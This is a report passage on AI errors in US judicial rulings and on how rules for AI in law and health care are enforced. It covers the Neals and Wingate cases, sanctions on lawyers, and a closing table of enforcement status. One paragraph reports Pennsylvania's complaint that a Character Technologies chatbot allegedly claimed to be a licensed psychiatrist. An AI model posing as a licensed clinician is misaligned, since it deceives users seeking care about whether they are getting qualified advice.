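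The two American federal judges who blamed AI for faulty rulings, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, had made no such disclosure. In July 2025, Neals withdrew an opinion in a lawsuit by shareholders of CorMedix, a drug company, after a lawyer pointed out made-up quotations and misreported outcomes. The same month, Wingate replaced an order that had blocked a Mississippi law on diversity programmes in public schools. The original order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that did not appear in the law.

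Neither judge publicly explained the cause until Senator Charles Grassley asked. In letters that Grassley released in October 2025, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft the order. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Neals replaced his unwritten ban on AI with a written policy. Wingate now requires a second person to review each draft and has staff attach printed copies of the cases it cites.

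These measures should catch fake citations, but they would not reveal that a clerk had let software decide which evidence mattered, because the opposing lawyer could not find that error by looking up a case. The only evidence of how much the judges relied on AI is their own account. A duty to preserve the tool's output, like the one in the Philippines, would give an appeal court a record to check.

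The federal judiciary's interim guidance of 31 July 2025 permits the use of AI, warns against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases, and advises users to verify everything the tools produce. It also suggests that judges consider whether to disclose that they used AI, and asks courts to write their own policies. Five months later, about a quarter of the federal judges who answered a survey still had no official policy for their chambers.

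Discipline is a weak check on federal judges. Anyone can file a misconduct complaint against a judge, and a judicial council can reprimand the judge or temporarily stop assigning them new cases. But a complaint cannot simply challenge the merits of a ruling, so a party would have to allege something else, such as a failure to supervise staff. Only Congress can remove a federal judge. Courts punish lawyers much more readily. A New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over fake citations from ChatGPT in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), and many similar penalties have followed.

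### The enforcement record

Authorities and courts have acted against some misuse of AI, but mostly under older laws on consumer protection, fraud, licensing and data protection. The new rules that require human judgment have hardly been tested.

In 2024, the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. He alleged that the company had exaggerated the software's accuracy by advertising a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.001%. The case did not concern who made the decisions. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to disclose more about how it measured accuracy.

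Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes the first action by a state medical board alleging that a chatbot practised medicine without authorisation. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's board filed a complaint against Character Technologies over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. The company points to its disclaimers and says its characters are fictional. The law firm also warns that human review may give a business little protection if it is nominal, late or unable to change the recommendation. The advice is sound, but the firm cites no ruling that establishes this point for clinical AI.

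A January 2026 article on Mondaq calls government enforcement on health-care AI "still nascent". Its main criminal example is a scheme whose defendants allegedly used AI to fake recordings of Medicare patients agreeing to receive products, which led to about $703 million in allegedly fraudulent claims. The prosecution was for fraud and did not concern a physician's independent judgment.

| Limit | Enforcement so far |
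|---|---|
| EU data-protection limits on solely automated decisions | Enforced: courts ruled against SCHUFA's position on credit scores and against Uber |
| Accuracy of judges' citations | Enforced in part: an appeal court overturned one order, and two federal judges withdrew or replaced their own |
| Lawyers' duty to check citations | Enforced often, with fines |
| Insurers' promises that clinicians decide | In litigation: parts of the Cigna and UnitedHealth cases survived early challenges in 2025 |
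| Ban on practising medicine without a licence, applied to a chatbot | Alleged in Pennsylvania's complaint |
| Texas SB 815 and Arizona HB 2175, on insurers' denials | In force, with no widely reported penalty |
| US federal judiciary's interim AI guidance | Advisory, with no penalties of its own |
| California AB 1979 and SB 503 | Not enforceable until 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act duties on high-risk systems in hospitals and courts | Not enforceable until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
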